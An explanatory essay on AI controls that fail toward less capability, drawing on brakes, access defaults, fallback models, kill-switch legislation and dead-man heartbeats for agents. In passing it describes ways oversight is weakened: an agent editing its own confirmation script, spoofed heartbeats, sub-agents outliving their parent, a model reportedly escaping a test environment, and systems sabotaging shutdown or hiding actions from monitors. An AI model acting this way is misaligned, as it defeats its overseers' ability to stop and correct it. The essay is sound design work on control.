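# Designing AI control mechanisms whose default failure direction is reduced capability

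## What it means for a control to fail toward less capability

A control on an AI system is anything that limits what the system can do, such as a content filter, a set of permissions, a licence or a law. Controls break, expire and go unsupervised. When that happens, some leave the system able to do less, while others leave it able to do as much as before, or more. Engineers faced this choice long before there were AI systems, for example when they designed railway brakes.

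### The brake that applies itself

In the simplest kind of air brake, a compressor on the locomotive feeds air through a pipe to a cylinder, and the pressure pushes the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the brakes stop working, and the driver finds out only when trying to stop. George Westinghouse's automatic brake, a nineteenth-century design that trains still use in developed form, instead applies the brakes when the pipe loses pressure. Each car has its own reservoir of compressed air and a valve that holds the brakes off while the locomotive keeps the brake pipe at full pressure (about 90 pounds per square inch on a North American freight train). When the pressure drops, the valve lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder, and the shoes grip the wheels. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose stops the train in the same way.

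The two brakes differ in their failure direction, meaning what a controlled system can do after its control breaks, lapses or goes unattended. A train with the simple brake can keep rolling after a hose bursts, but one with Westinghouse's brake has to stop. Westinghouse's hose is no stronger, and his train will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong except the hose.

Not every railway company welcomed self-acting brakes. In an 1879 House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard, a member named Baxter said that officials had looked into 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876, and that efficient brakes might have prevented or softened 952 of them. That figure is for better brakes in general, and self-application was only one of the things the government wanted. The government's Board of Trade had been pressing the companies since 1858. Baxter quoted the chairman of the London and North Western Railway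 as saying that its directors "set their faces against self-acting brakes". Colonel Makins defended the companies on more practical grounds. He said his own company had ordered automatic brakes but couldn't get them delivered, that fitting all its vehicles would cost £75,000 to £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year for upkeep, and that even the Westinghouse brake sometimes failed.

Makins was speaking as an operator, the person or organisation that runs the controlled system and bears the consequences when something restricts it. He was also describing delivery pressure, in which deadlines, customers, revenue and rivals push people to keep a system running or ship it. His points were reasonable, and they all favoured waiting.

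Ten years later, Parliament stopped waiting and passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which gave the Board of Trade power to order companies to fit passenger trains with a brake "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". The same list of conditions required the brake to be in regular daily use. This was useful because drivers who use a brake every day are likely to find its faults early.

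A train with Westinghouse brakes does not always fail toward stopping. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes an exception on 6 July 2013. An engineer had parked an oil train on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and released the automatic brake, leaving the train on seven hand brakes and the locomotives' independent brake. The independent brake uses air pressure to hold the shoes on. The lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. With no compressor running, the air leaked away at about one pound per square inch per minute, and the independent brake weakened. The automatic brake might have held the train, but it responds only to a large enough difference in pressure, and the leak was too slow to create one. When investigators assembled a similar train and let it leak, the automatic brake never came on. An hour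 after the shutdown, the train rolled away and derailed in the middle of town, killing forty-seven people.

Which way a control fails depends on the particular fault. A train's automatic brake stops the train when a hose bursts but not when there is a slow leak, though both faults reduce the pressure.

### Permission rather than exclusion

Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, brought the same idea into computer security in 1975. Their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One principle, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." If nobody has decided whether a program may open a file, the system doesn't let it.

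Their argument assumes that designers of a large system will get some things wrong and overlook others. If the mechanism works by granting permission, a mistake will tend to block access, and someone who needed that access will soon complain. If it works by listing exclusions, a mistake will tend to allow access, and it can go unnoticed for as long as the system runs because ordinary work seldom involves attempting things that should be forbidden.

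Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software overnight, after the staff leave. The agent reads bug reports, edits code, runs tests, updates outside libraries and deploys finished fixes to the live service. The company could give it a list of systems it may touch. If the test server is missing from that list, the agent's first job fails, and an engineer sees the failure in the morning and adds the server. Alternatively, the company could give the agent access to the whole network except for a list of forbidden systems. Someone might then forget to list the payroll database, in which case the agent can read everyone's salary and the company may never find out.

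The list of permitted systems is a restrictive default, a rule that reduces the agent's capability whenever a valid, current permission is missing. Engineers also call this fail-closed. The list of forbidden systems is a permissive default, or fail-open, because the agent can use any system that nobody thought to list.

The principle has lasted. The security author Smith (2012) counted it among five of the original eight that still thrive, though people who work on access control now tend to call it "deny by default". He thinks the 1975 wording also covers safety and control systems, and he illustrates it with a shop's back door, which stays locked against thieves but has a panic lock so that people inside can get out in an emergency. (Refusal isn't always the safe answer, and a door that refused in both directions would be a death trap.)

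People notice a wrong refusal because it stops them working, so they complain and the company corrects it. Wrong permissions don't prompt complaints, so the permission list can only grow if the company edits it only when someone complains.

Permissive defaults are easy to find in AI products. Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service for running OpenAI's models, passes prompts and answers through classifiers that look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes unfiltered and returns the normal success code. The response contains an error message showing that the filter didn't run. Developers can make the default restrictive by checking for that message and discarding the answer, but those who don't check get the permissive default without having chosen it.

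The company with the overnight agent would face the same choice in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Operators can write hooks, small scripts that can inspect an action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook can block the action by printing a decision to block it or, more simply, by ending with exit code 2. Any other error code is a "non-blocking error" and execution continues. So if a hook meant to catch destructive commands crashes in the ordinary way, usually with code 1, it doesn't block them. A newer setting, described in the independent guide claude.nagdy.me, lets the operator choose to block the action when a hook fails. When a hook runs normally and reports no decision, the action must still pass the tool's usual permission rules, according to Anthropic's 2026 documentation. How much a missing hook matters depends on how strict those rules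 are.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and reliable

Peacock (1968), in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, remarked that railway brakes had always had a large "fail-safe" element, but that nobody had precisely defined the term. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that car engineers still used it and related terms in conflicting senses, and proposed definitions that carry over well to AI.

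A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For controls on AI, the useful definition is a condition the system can enter *and remain in* without causing serious harm. The train above Lac-Mégantic stood still for an hour after its engine stopped, but it was not in a safe state because it could not remain stationary.

For a combination of faults f, let o(f) be 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. Let p(f) be the performance still available and p₀ the performance expected of a system with no faults. Suppose the company runs its overnight agent with a monitor, a second program that reads the agent's actions and halts it if they look dangerous. If the monitor crashes, four things could happen.

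| Term | Condition | The overnight agent after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ p₀ | A spare monitor takes over and work goes on at full speed |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p(f) < p₀ | The agent goes on, but makes only small changes that staff can easily undo |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | The agent finishes or undoes its current step, then stops |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | The agent goes on with full access and nothing watching it |

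A customer can't tell a fail-operational system from a fail-unsafe one, because the service continues uninterrupted in both cases. The difference is that the fail-operational system has a spare monitor. Keeping a system both running and safe after a fault generally takes duplicated parts. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system with two motors. When one motor develops a fault, it stops applying any force. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the turning force the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply less than that but enough to drive safely.

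An agent can keep working after its monitor falls silent, just as the car keeps steering after the motor goes limp. Judging failure direction therefore means looking at what the agent can still do, not at whether the monitor stopped neatly. Stolte and colleagues also insist that each label holds only for the faults someone has considered. Calling a whole system fail-safe would require knowing every possible combination of faults, which they call "challenging to say the least".

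Reliability, or how rarely a control fails, is separate from the direction in which it fails. Suppose a filter works 99.9% of the time and fails open. At a million requests a day, a thousand go through unfiltered, and if overload causes the failures, someone who can overload the filter can choose which thousand. Better engineering could cut the number to a hundred. Making the filter fail closed would turn every failure into a refusal, which the operator would hear about.

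### How far down, and on what condition

An AI system can lose capability by degrees. The reduced level of service it drops to is its fallback. For the overnight agent, the options run roughly from mildest to most severe:

1. Slower. The agent keeps its access, but can make only a few changes an hour.
2. A weaker model. A less capable model takes over and attempts only routine fixes.
3. Fewer tools. The agent can edit and test code, but can't reach the live service or the internet.
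4. Read-only. The agent reads code and logs and leaves a report for the morning, but changes nothing.
5. Stopped. The agent does no work, and its passwords and keys no longer open anything.

The order is only rough, because the rungs take away different things. Slowing the agent gives people more time to intervene, which helps if someone is available to do so. A weaker model with access to the live service could easily do more damage than a stronger one that can only read. Even a full stop has to be timed carefully. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem for an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may be badly disruptive. Stopping an agent halfway through reorganising a customer database raises the same difficulty.

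Three questions help identify the failure direction of any such arrangement: what must keep happening for the system to continue, who or what supplies it, and what the system can still do when it stops. For the automatic brake, the air pressure in the pipe must stay up, and the locomotive's compressor supplies it. If the pressure drops quickly enough, the train can only stand still.

Suppose the overnight agent's only control is a kill switch, which stops a system when someone sends an order to stop. Then nothing has to keep happening for the agent to go on, nobody has to supply anything, and at three in the morning, with the whole staff asleep, it can do everything it could do at six in the evening. (A dead-man switch, which acts when an expected signal stops arriving, changes those answers.)

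Or suppose the agent's access to the live service lapses at midnight every night unless the engineer on call confirms it. Without the confirmation, the agent drops to the third rung, where it can still write and test fixes that wait until morning. This default is restrictive on paper, but the engineer may get tired of staying up and write a script that sends the confirmation whether or not anyone is paying attention. And since the agent's job is to maintain the company's software, it may well be able to edit that script.

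## When less capability is the safer state, and when it is not

Suppose the engineer on call goes to bed without confirming, and at midnight the overnight agent loses its access to the live service. The company is better off only if three things are true:

1. The agent has a safe state to drop to.
2. The agent can reach it in time, before the damage is done.
3. Wrongly carrying on costs far more than wrongly stopping.

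On an ordinary night, all three conditions hold. Yesterday's version of the software keeps serving customers, withdrawing a password takes seconds, and a needless restriction at worst delays some bug fixes until morning. The conditions may not hold if the agent is interrupted halfway through moving the customer database to a new server, because a half-moved database isn't a safe state. And if the agent has already emailed the payroll file to a stranger, restricting it won't get the file back.

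### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that continuing is harmful, H the size of the harm, and C the full cost of restricting the system. Continuing costs pH on average, while restricting costs C whether or not anything was wrong. So the company should restrict the agent when

pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

Suppose a lost night costs the company $50,000 and a destroyed customer database would cost it $20 million. The break-even probability is 50,000 / 20,000,000, or 0.25%, so the company should stop the agent even when it is 99.7% sure nothing is wrong.

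C must include any harm that stopping causes. If cutting off the agent has a 1% chance of corrupting records that cost $3 million to rebuild, C rises by $30,000 and the break-even probability rises to 0.4%. The rule also assumes that restriction prevents all of the harm H. If it comes late and prevents only a share r, the condition becomes p > C/(rH), so the break-even probability doubles when restriction prevents only half the harm.

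A low break-even point causes many false trips, or restrictions triggered when nothing dangerous is happening. Suppose a provider runs a million of these overnight jobs a year, and one in 10,000 would end in disaster if not stopped. Its monitor catches 99% of the dangerous jobs and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Jobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

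Of the 10,098 jobs that the monitor flags, 99 are dangerous, or about 0.98%. That is almost four times the break-even probability, so customers should put up with the trips under the rule, even though those who see about 101 false trips for every real one will conclude that the monitor is broken. An average trip costs $50,000 and prevents about $196,000 of expected harm. If disasters were ten times rarer, the same monitor would prevent only about $20,000 of expected harm per trip, and the provider should either leave flagged jobs running or find a cheaper way to restrict them.

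The break-even probability also depends on whose losses are counted. An operator bears most of C, but much of H may fall on other people. If the operator would pay only $2 million of the $20 million, its break-even probability is 2.5%. Society would then benefit from stopping a flagged job, which has a 0.98% probability of harm, but the operator would benefit from continuing it, even if both calculate correctly.

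### Refusing control of a machine

Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default assumes that a refusal leaves the system in a safe state. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that this was true because they were thinking about the use of information. If Alice asks to read a file and the system wrongly refuses, she has the same information as before. But if she asks to take control of a machine and the system refuses, the machine keeps doing whatever made her want to intervene.

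One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. Attackers flooded its internet connection with traffic, and the heaters rebooted when they couldn't reach their server. Because the attack continued, they kept rebooting until the heating shut down. After a freezing week, the system was disconnected by hand and reconnected behind a firewall. Massacci suggests it could have been worse if the software had also blocked manual access.

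Massacci's deadliest examples are the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, both involving Boeing 737 Max aircraft. Faulty sensor readings led anti-stall software to push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In Massacci's computing terms, the Ethiopian Airlines pilots asked for administrator rights at 05:43:11, and nine seconds later the software denied them and put the aircraft into its final dive.

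That stretches the facts a little. The software had no permission check for the pilots to fail, and their switches did move the tail surface slightly before the software moved it back further. But the crashes support his main point that leaving people without control can be the dangerous outcome. Boeing's redesign suggests a way to keep the restrictive default. It compares two sensors and prevents the software from acting when they disagree, so a fault now reduces what the automation can do and leaves the pilots in charge. Designers of physical systems therefore have to consider whose capability a control reduces.

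Giving people more control has its own risks. Massacci imagines an expert pilot, always on duty, who could take over any troubled aircraft by satellite, and notes the danger of a terrorist being able to do the same. He also complains that the instruction in a US government catalogue of security measures to choose between failing open and failing closed comes with no guidance on how organisations should decide.

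### A thousand cautious cars

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was operating about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described some cars halting at dead lights with their hazard lights blinking and others halting in the middle of the intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

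Waymo explained what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited in already jammed streets.

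Waiting for confirmation is a restrictive default, and it causes little disruption when one car does it at one dead traffic light. When hundreds of cars wait at once, the disruption is much more than hundreds of times as great. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. Axios added that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block the emergency services. The same power cut caused the cars' requests for confirmation, overloaded the system for answering them and made the streets a worse place to stop.

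The safe state for a robotaxi is parked at the kerb. A car stopped in an intersection is not in a safe state, and it has to keep driving to reach one. When Waymo paused its service, it directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves.

Afterwards, Waymo began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars would cross dead lights "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures with the city and update its training for first responders. The software change makes the default more permissive, and it may well be right. If there were no collisions in the 7,000 crossings, the risk per crossing is probably below about one in 2,300, by a standard rule of thumb. However, the cars that held back may have been at harder intersections, so the risk of crossing there could be higher.

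### The cost of stopping grows with use

As Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after their release, barring foreign nationals from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Access returned on 1 July.

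This was a nuisance, but customers had been working without Fable 5 the week before. The same order after three years of use would cost far more, because companies would have given the model more jobs and many of the people who used to do those jobs would have left or got out of practice. Some invented figures for the overnight agent's employer show the effect, with H held at $20 million.

| What the company has come to rely on | C | Break-even p |
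|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes bugs at night | $50,000 | 0.25% |
| It also handles orders and refunds | $1 million | 5% |
| Nobody on the staff can handle them by hand any more | $5 million | 25% |
| The same, but a tested weaker model can take over | $200,000 | 1% |

H would probably grow as well, since an agent that runs more of the company can also wreck more of it, but nothing guarantees that the two grow in step. (Some firms have chosen permissive defaults after an outage showed them how large C was.)

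Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) describes several bills before the US Congress, including an AI Kill Switch Act that would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. He advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. If they don't, an official with the power to order a shutdown may have to be 25% sure of disaster before doing so, and evidence that strong may come too late.

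### A weaker model in reserve

Regulators could lower C by requiring AI providers to keep an older, weaker, safer model in reserve and to test switching to it in advance, much as hospitals keep backup power. If a provider had good evidence that its best model was helping with an attack, or launching one, it could send customers' requests to that reserve model, using prompts already adapted for it.

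Falling back to an older model wouldn't work everywhere. The same jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, may also work on the older model. If the problem goes back several generations, the last trustworthy model may be too weak to do the job. Speed can matter too. A student can wait an hour for a tutor, but a machine in motion may need a replacement model within seconds, which means paying for idle chips to keep one ready.

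Anthropic already does a version of this for individual requests. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests instead. The company said this happened in under 5% of sessions and admitted that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". It had deliberately flagged some requests that were probably harmless as a safety margin, and for biology it blocked nearly everything, as the decision rule implies when H is very large.

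As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, the 5% covers every fallback, justified or not, so it isn't the false positive rate. Users did notice unjustified fallbacks. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said routine defensive terms often sent security questions to Opus 4.8. A security team would see far more of this than most customers, since its ordinary work looks like what the classifiers are meant to catch. After the July relaunch, it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported complaints that the filters were blocking many software tasks. Anthropic had warned that the classifier it added for the relaunch would flag more harmless coding requests.

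In independent tests, the fallback made these mistakes much less damaging. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers therefore flagged more than a third of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly. The downgrade reduced performance more on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks Opus 4.8 took over, though the two groups contained different tasks.

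Switching to a weaker model is a restriction only if that model lacks the dangerous ability. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report led to the June export controls. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would not have protected anyone, although the finding also suggests that Fable 5 added little danger in this case.

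Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Fable 5 at first silently gave weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the downgrades visible. Users can't complain about a downgrade they don't know about, so mistaken ones are likely to go uncorrected if they're hidden.

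The complaints, or similar ones, have had an effect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. In November, Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic called as strong as before. A better classifier and a laxer one would both block fewer requests, so outsiders can't tell which explains the drop without knowing how many dangerous requests now get through.

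Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a stranger might be able to downgrade the company's overnight agent by putting alarming text in a bug report. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically by default. Developers who use the API, the interface for other companies' software, have to set up this fallback first, or a flagged request stops.

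### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have a stricter version of the reserve model. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them.

The engineers first work out a recovery region R, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the machine back without breaking a safety limit. For many machines, they can find a quantity V(x), similar to energy, that depends on the machine's state x (such as its position and speed) and never rises while the simple controller is in charge. R is then every state where V(x) ≤ c, with c small enough that no state in R breaks a limit. Before passing on a command from the complex controller, the module predicts the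 resulting state. If that state is inside R, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and the machine stays inside R because V cannot rise.

The switch therefore happens while recovery is still possible, and a competent controller takes over. This would suit a robotaxi, whose simple controller could pull over instead of stopping dead. It suits the overnight agent less well, because no equation predicts how a company's systems will respond to the next command. The nearest substitute for R is the set of steps that staff could undo. That set includes editing code if someone has saved the previous version, but not emailing every customer. The module also depends on accurate readings of the machine's state, so a faulty sensor like those on the 737 Max could defeat it.

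### Practising without the AI

Sometimes people are the only fallback. A chemical plant may have emergency valves that shut a unit down without AI, but staff still have to run the plant until the AI comes back. Managers can test whether the staff are able to do this by having them work for 72 hours without the AI, at first in a simulator. They might set a target, such as 30 minutes to steady the unit by hand, and measure how long it takes. They may learn that some newer operators have never run the unit with the AI switched off.

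A useful drill sets in advance which readings should trigger the change to manual control, and authorizes the operators on shift to make it without waiting for the AI team. It also gives managers a measured value of C instead of a guess. When the AI is put back into service, it can start by only giving advice, while the operators keep control and compare its suggestions with their own decisions. This gives them more practice and a chance to notice if the original fault remains.

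## Dead-man switches: stopping when a signal stops

Even if staff can manage well without the AI, something still has to take it out of service. A kill switch relies on people to do this. Someone has to notice the trouble, someone with authority has to decide to act, the order has to reach the system, and the order has to work. If each of these four steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the system stops about 81% of the time and keeps running the other 19%.

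A dead-man switch lets the agent run only while a repeated signal, the heartbeat, keeps arriving. If the engineer falls ill, the office loses its connection or the sending machine crashes, the heartbeat stops and the agent stops too, even if nobody has noticed the problem.

That doesn't make the kill switch redundant, because a dead-man switch can't detect danger. An engineer may sit at her desk faithfully sending heartbeats while the agent corrupts the customer database. Once she notices, she needs a way to stop it, and the simplest way is to stop sending. A broken connection can't block that order, since it has the same effect. (Westinghouse's driver brakes on the same principle.)

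### The kill switches proposed in 2026

American politicians have mostly proposed kill switches. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would require some companies that offer an AI system to others as a service to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut the system down. It would apply if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the system and the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Regulators writing the rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

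The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. These include sabotage of a shutdown order, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger fine comes to at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company making more than that from the model might find it cheaper to pay than to obey, although the government could also take it to court.

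Officials can't respond to an incident they don't know about, and a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it, which is a long delay. The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described this as part of an internal evaluation, so it could argue that the exclusion applied. Officials could reply that a test stops being a test when it reaches someone else's servers. The bill should specify whether the exclusion covers such cases before it is needed.

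California has gone in the same direction. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom gave a state agency until 16 November to send him recommendations on several measures, including a "kill switch" for frontier models that independent organisations would continually check. The recommendations, published on 18 November with the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers would have to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut their models down, and they would have 48 hours to report critical incidents instead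 of the current 15 days. None of this is law yet, and legislators can't propose new bills until they return on 7 December.

In Lawfare's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who activates a kill switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. The June export order against Anthropic shows why this matters, because it shut off far more than officials had intended. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "standardless". *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises his wider argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

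The House bill improves on that by naming an official, listing triggers and calling for a proportionate response. The triggers are still broad, since a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

But under either plan, if officials are slow, divided or unaware, the model stays on. Silence leads to restriction at only one point in the House bill. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails and the order stands.

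### What the pedal measured

Railways needed a control that would stop a train without anyone giving an order. A steam locomotive carried a fireman to feed the boiler, so a second person was in the cab if the driver collapsed. Electric trains and trams had no boiler, so their drivers could work alone. Engineers therefore fitted a dead-man's handle, a sprung control that the driver has to hold down. Letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes. Other trains use a pedal instead.

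On the morning of 31 January 2003, the driver of a four-car train south of Sydney had a heart attack shortly after leaving Waterfall station. It had a dead-man's pedal, but the brakes didn't come on. The train entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and left the track, killing him and six passengers.

Peter McInerney, who led the official inquiry, concluded that the weight of the unconscious driver's legs had kept the pedal down. The pedal detected only pressure, so it would respond if a driver fell out of the seat but could miss a heavy driver who slumped in it. The railway had known about this weakness for years. Some drivers also appeared to have wedged signalling flags against their pedals to rest their legs. The guard at the back of the train had an emergency brake, in effect a kill switch, but didn't use it.

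Vigilance devices are a harder test of whether the driver is alert. At intervals, a light comes on in the cab, followed by a buzzer, and the train brakes unless the driver presses a button. On many trains, moving the ordinary controls also counts as a response, so a busy driver seldom sees the light. An unconscious driver can't press the button on cue, but a drowsy one may press it out of habit without having looked at the track.

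How long the device waits for a response also matters. A train at 117 km/h covers nearly two kilometres in a minute, so a one-minute wait could easily have been too long at Waterfall.

### How long to wait for a missing beat

The same problem arises with a software heartbeat, and here the cost of impatience is easy to calculate. Suppose the overnight agent expects a heartbeat every T seconds, the network loses a fraction q of them, and the switch trips after k missed beats in a row. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so if each loss is independent of the others, the number of false trips a day is roughly

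(86,400 / T) × qᵏ.

With T at 10 seconds and q at 1%, the results are:

| Missed beats before tripping (k) | False trips | Delay after the sender fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 a day | up to 10 seconds |
| 2 | 6 a week | 10 to 20 seconds |
| 3 | one in four months | 20 to 30 seconds |
| 4 | one in 32 years | 30 to 40 seconds |

The delay varies because the sender may fail just after sending a beat or just before the next one is due.

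Requiring one more missed beat before stopping delays the stop by only ten seconds and, if losses are independent, makes false trips a hundred times rarer. Real networks, however, lose beats in bursts, when a router restarts or a cable fails. Suppose the average loss rate is still 1%, but after one lost beat the next has a 50% chance of being lost too. The network still loses about 86 beats a day, now in about 43 bursts, a quarter of which last three beats or more. With k at 3, that makes about 11 false trips a day, more than a thousand times the estimate in the table.

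Sending heartbeats more often wouldn't help, because a 30-second outage would block all of them. The company needs to know how often its connection goes down for longer than the switch's timeout. If its logs show two such outages a month, it should expect two false trips a month. It can reduce false trips by also sending the heartbeat over a second route that doesn't share the first one's cables or power supply.

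Bursts also affect many agents at once. A thousand agents that depend on one network will all stop when it fails, much as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut, and all will need restarting together. An attacker could also stop the agents deliberately by blocking the heartbeat.

An operator who is tired of false trips can raise k. At k = 360, false trips will be very rare. The company can still tell an auditor that it has a dead-man switch, but the agent can run for an hour with nobody there.

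### Stopping sub-agents with their parent

Stopping the overnight agent may not stop its work. An agent can hand parts of a job to sub-agents, one to edit code and another to run tests, and those may start more. Ordinary software has had this problem for decades. On Linux, when a program ends, the programs it started, which programmers call orphans, normally keep running, and the operating system assigns them a new parent.

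The company could keep a register of every sub-agent and send each one a stop order, but this is another kill switch, and it would miss any unregistered sub-agent. Alternatively, each agent could send heartbeats to the sub-agents it started, so that they stop when it does. This needs no register, but the delays add up. With three levels below the main agent and a delay of up to 30 seconds at each, the lowest sub-agents could run for 90 seconds after the main agent stops. If every agent listened directly to the company's heartbeat instead, they would all stop within 30 seconds of it ending, but the sub-agents of a crashed agent would keep running. It therefore makes sense for each sub-agent to require both signals.

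A maximum lifespan deals with orphans that slip through. If the company gives every sub-agent 15 minutes, a forgotten one can do 15 minutes' damage. The limit has to include descendants, though, so that a sub-agent with two minutes left can start another with at most two minutes. Otherwise each could start a successor just before expiring, and the line would never end. (Leases apply the same idea to the agent's authority as a whole.)

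The switch also shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. An instruction to check for the heartbeat and stop if it is missing works only if the agent follows it. It is safer for the services the agent uses to refuse its passwords and keys when the heartbeat stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial kill switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It can halt one request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An operator still has to give the order, but there is no obvious reason why a missing heartbeat couldn't trigger the same block. Others have proposed putting dead-man circuits in AI chips.

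None of this can stop a sub-agent that belongs to another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can stop everything by itself only in the first kind. If the overnight agent hires another firm's agent to test some code, the company can withdraw that agent's access to the company's servers, but it can't stop the agent from using whatever it has already copied.

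### What a heartbeat has to prove

The engineer's script, which confirmed the agent's access at midnight, had the same effect as a weight on the pedal. Programmers sometimes do the same thing by accident. Many small computers, such as those in cars and medical devices, have a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine unless the software resets the timer regularly. If a programmer puts the reset in a background routine that keeps running after the main program has frozen, the watchdog won't restart the machine.

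So the heartbeat should come from the thing whose presence matters, and it should be hard to produce unless that thing is working. For the overnight agent, the company could choose among several kinds:

| Heartbeat | What its arrival shows |
|---|---|
| The same message every 10 seconds | The sending machine is on, or something is imitating it |
| A summary that the monitor computes from the agent's latest actions | Something has processed those actions |
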